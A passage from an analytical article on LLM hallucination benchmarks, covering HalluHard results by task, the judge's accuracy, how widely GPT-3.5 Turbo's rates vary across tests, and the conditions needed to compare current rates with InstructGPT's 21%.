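| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The claims closest to closed-domain hallucinations are those that cite a real source correctly but misreport its content. Their share of all claims is the last column minus the reference failures. It fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Claude but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2.

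Search also gave both models more correct references, and therefore more chances to misreport a real source. But both became more faithful to the sources they cited. Among claims with a correct reference, the share that the source didn't support fell from 74% to 24% for Claude and from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

These figures don't show how often the models would misreport a document they had in full. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The judge could open these, but the models couldn't open them from their search results, so a model might have read only an abstract and filled in the rest from memory. Fan and colleagues suggest that the kind of source also matters. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to open and summarize correctly, while GPT cited more research papers.

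The judge can make mistakes in both directions. On a sample of just over 120 claims, it agreed with two postgraduate students' joint labels on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. It also receives at most about 1,500 words of retrieved text per claim, so it may miss support elsewhere in a long paper. An error rate of about 12% on content is too small to explain a content failure rate of 51.6%, but could account for a good part of Claude's 29.5%.

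Fan and colleagues chose not to supply documents because they think closed-domain tests partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the source. A model might add a true fact that it learned in training, which is a different fault from making something up. They are right that the two errors have different causes, but the difference matters less to a user who asked what a contract says, because a clause from outside the contract is wrong in either case.

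### Rankings by task

HalluHard's results also depend on the task. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower rate than GPT-5.2 on law (33.0% vs. 35.6%), research questions (29.6% vs. 52.6%) and medical guidelines (29.2% vs. 48.8%). GPT-5.2 had a lower rate on programming, 15.8% against Claude's 29.0%. The programming rates count whole responses that contain an invented package or function, so Claude's overall average of 30.2% combines two different units.

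HALoGEN, a benchmark that Ravichander and colleagues published in 2025, had already shown a similar pattern. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones on tasks that call for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where they should refuse. Replacing a small model with a larger one may therefore make answers more faithful without making the model decline more reliably when the source lacks the answer.

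One model's hallucination rate can vary widely between tests, even when every task supplies a source. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which researchers have tested often, had a rate of 1.9% on Vectara's old test, 6% and 26% on two of Niu and colleagues' tasks, and 44% on the difficult passages that Bao and colleagues chose. The tests may have used different versions of the model, but that is unlikely to explain a range this wide.

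### Comparing a current rate with InstructGPT's 21%

Since GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate can be either 1.9% or 44%, a current model's rate is hard to compare with the 21% that OpenAI's labelers found for InstructGPT. Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's test doesn't show that hallucination has fallen by a third since 2022, and its 31.0% on FACTS Grounding doesn't show that the problem has become worse. For a fair comparison, these conditions would have to match:

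- The requests would need the same mix of tasks and similar sources. OpenAI's test mixed several tasks, and its sources were short.
- The models would need the same instruction. Vectara and FACTS Grounding tell models outright to use only the source, while some of OpenAI's customers may only have implied it.
- True additions and likely inferences would have to count the same way, which OpenAI's guidelines left unclear.
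- Each verdict would have to cover a whole output, and the outputs would need to be of similar length.
- Refusals, thin answers and failed attempts at the task would need the same treatment.
- The judges would have to be equally good at catching errors in both models' outputs, and equally unlikely to raise false alarms.
- The comparison would need a clear baseline, since OpenAI published both 21% and 17.2% for InstructGPT.

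Adjusting published rates for all of these differences would require too many guesses. It would be more reliable to give a current model the 2022 prompts and have the same people label its outputs and InstructGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which.
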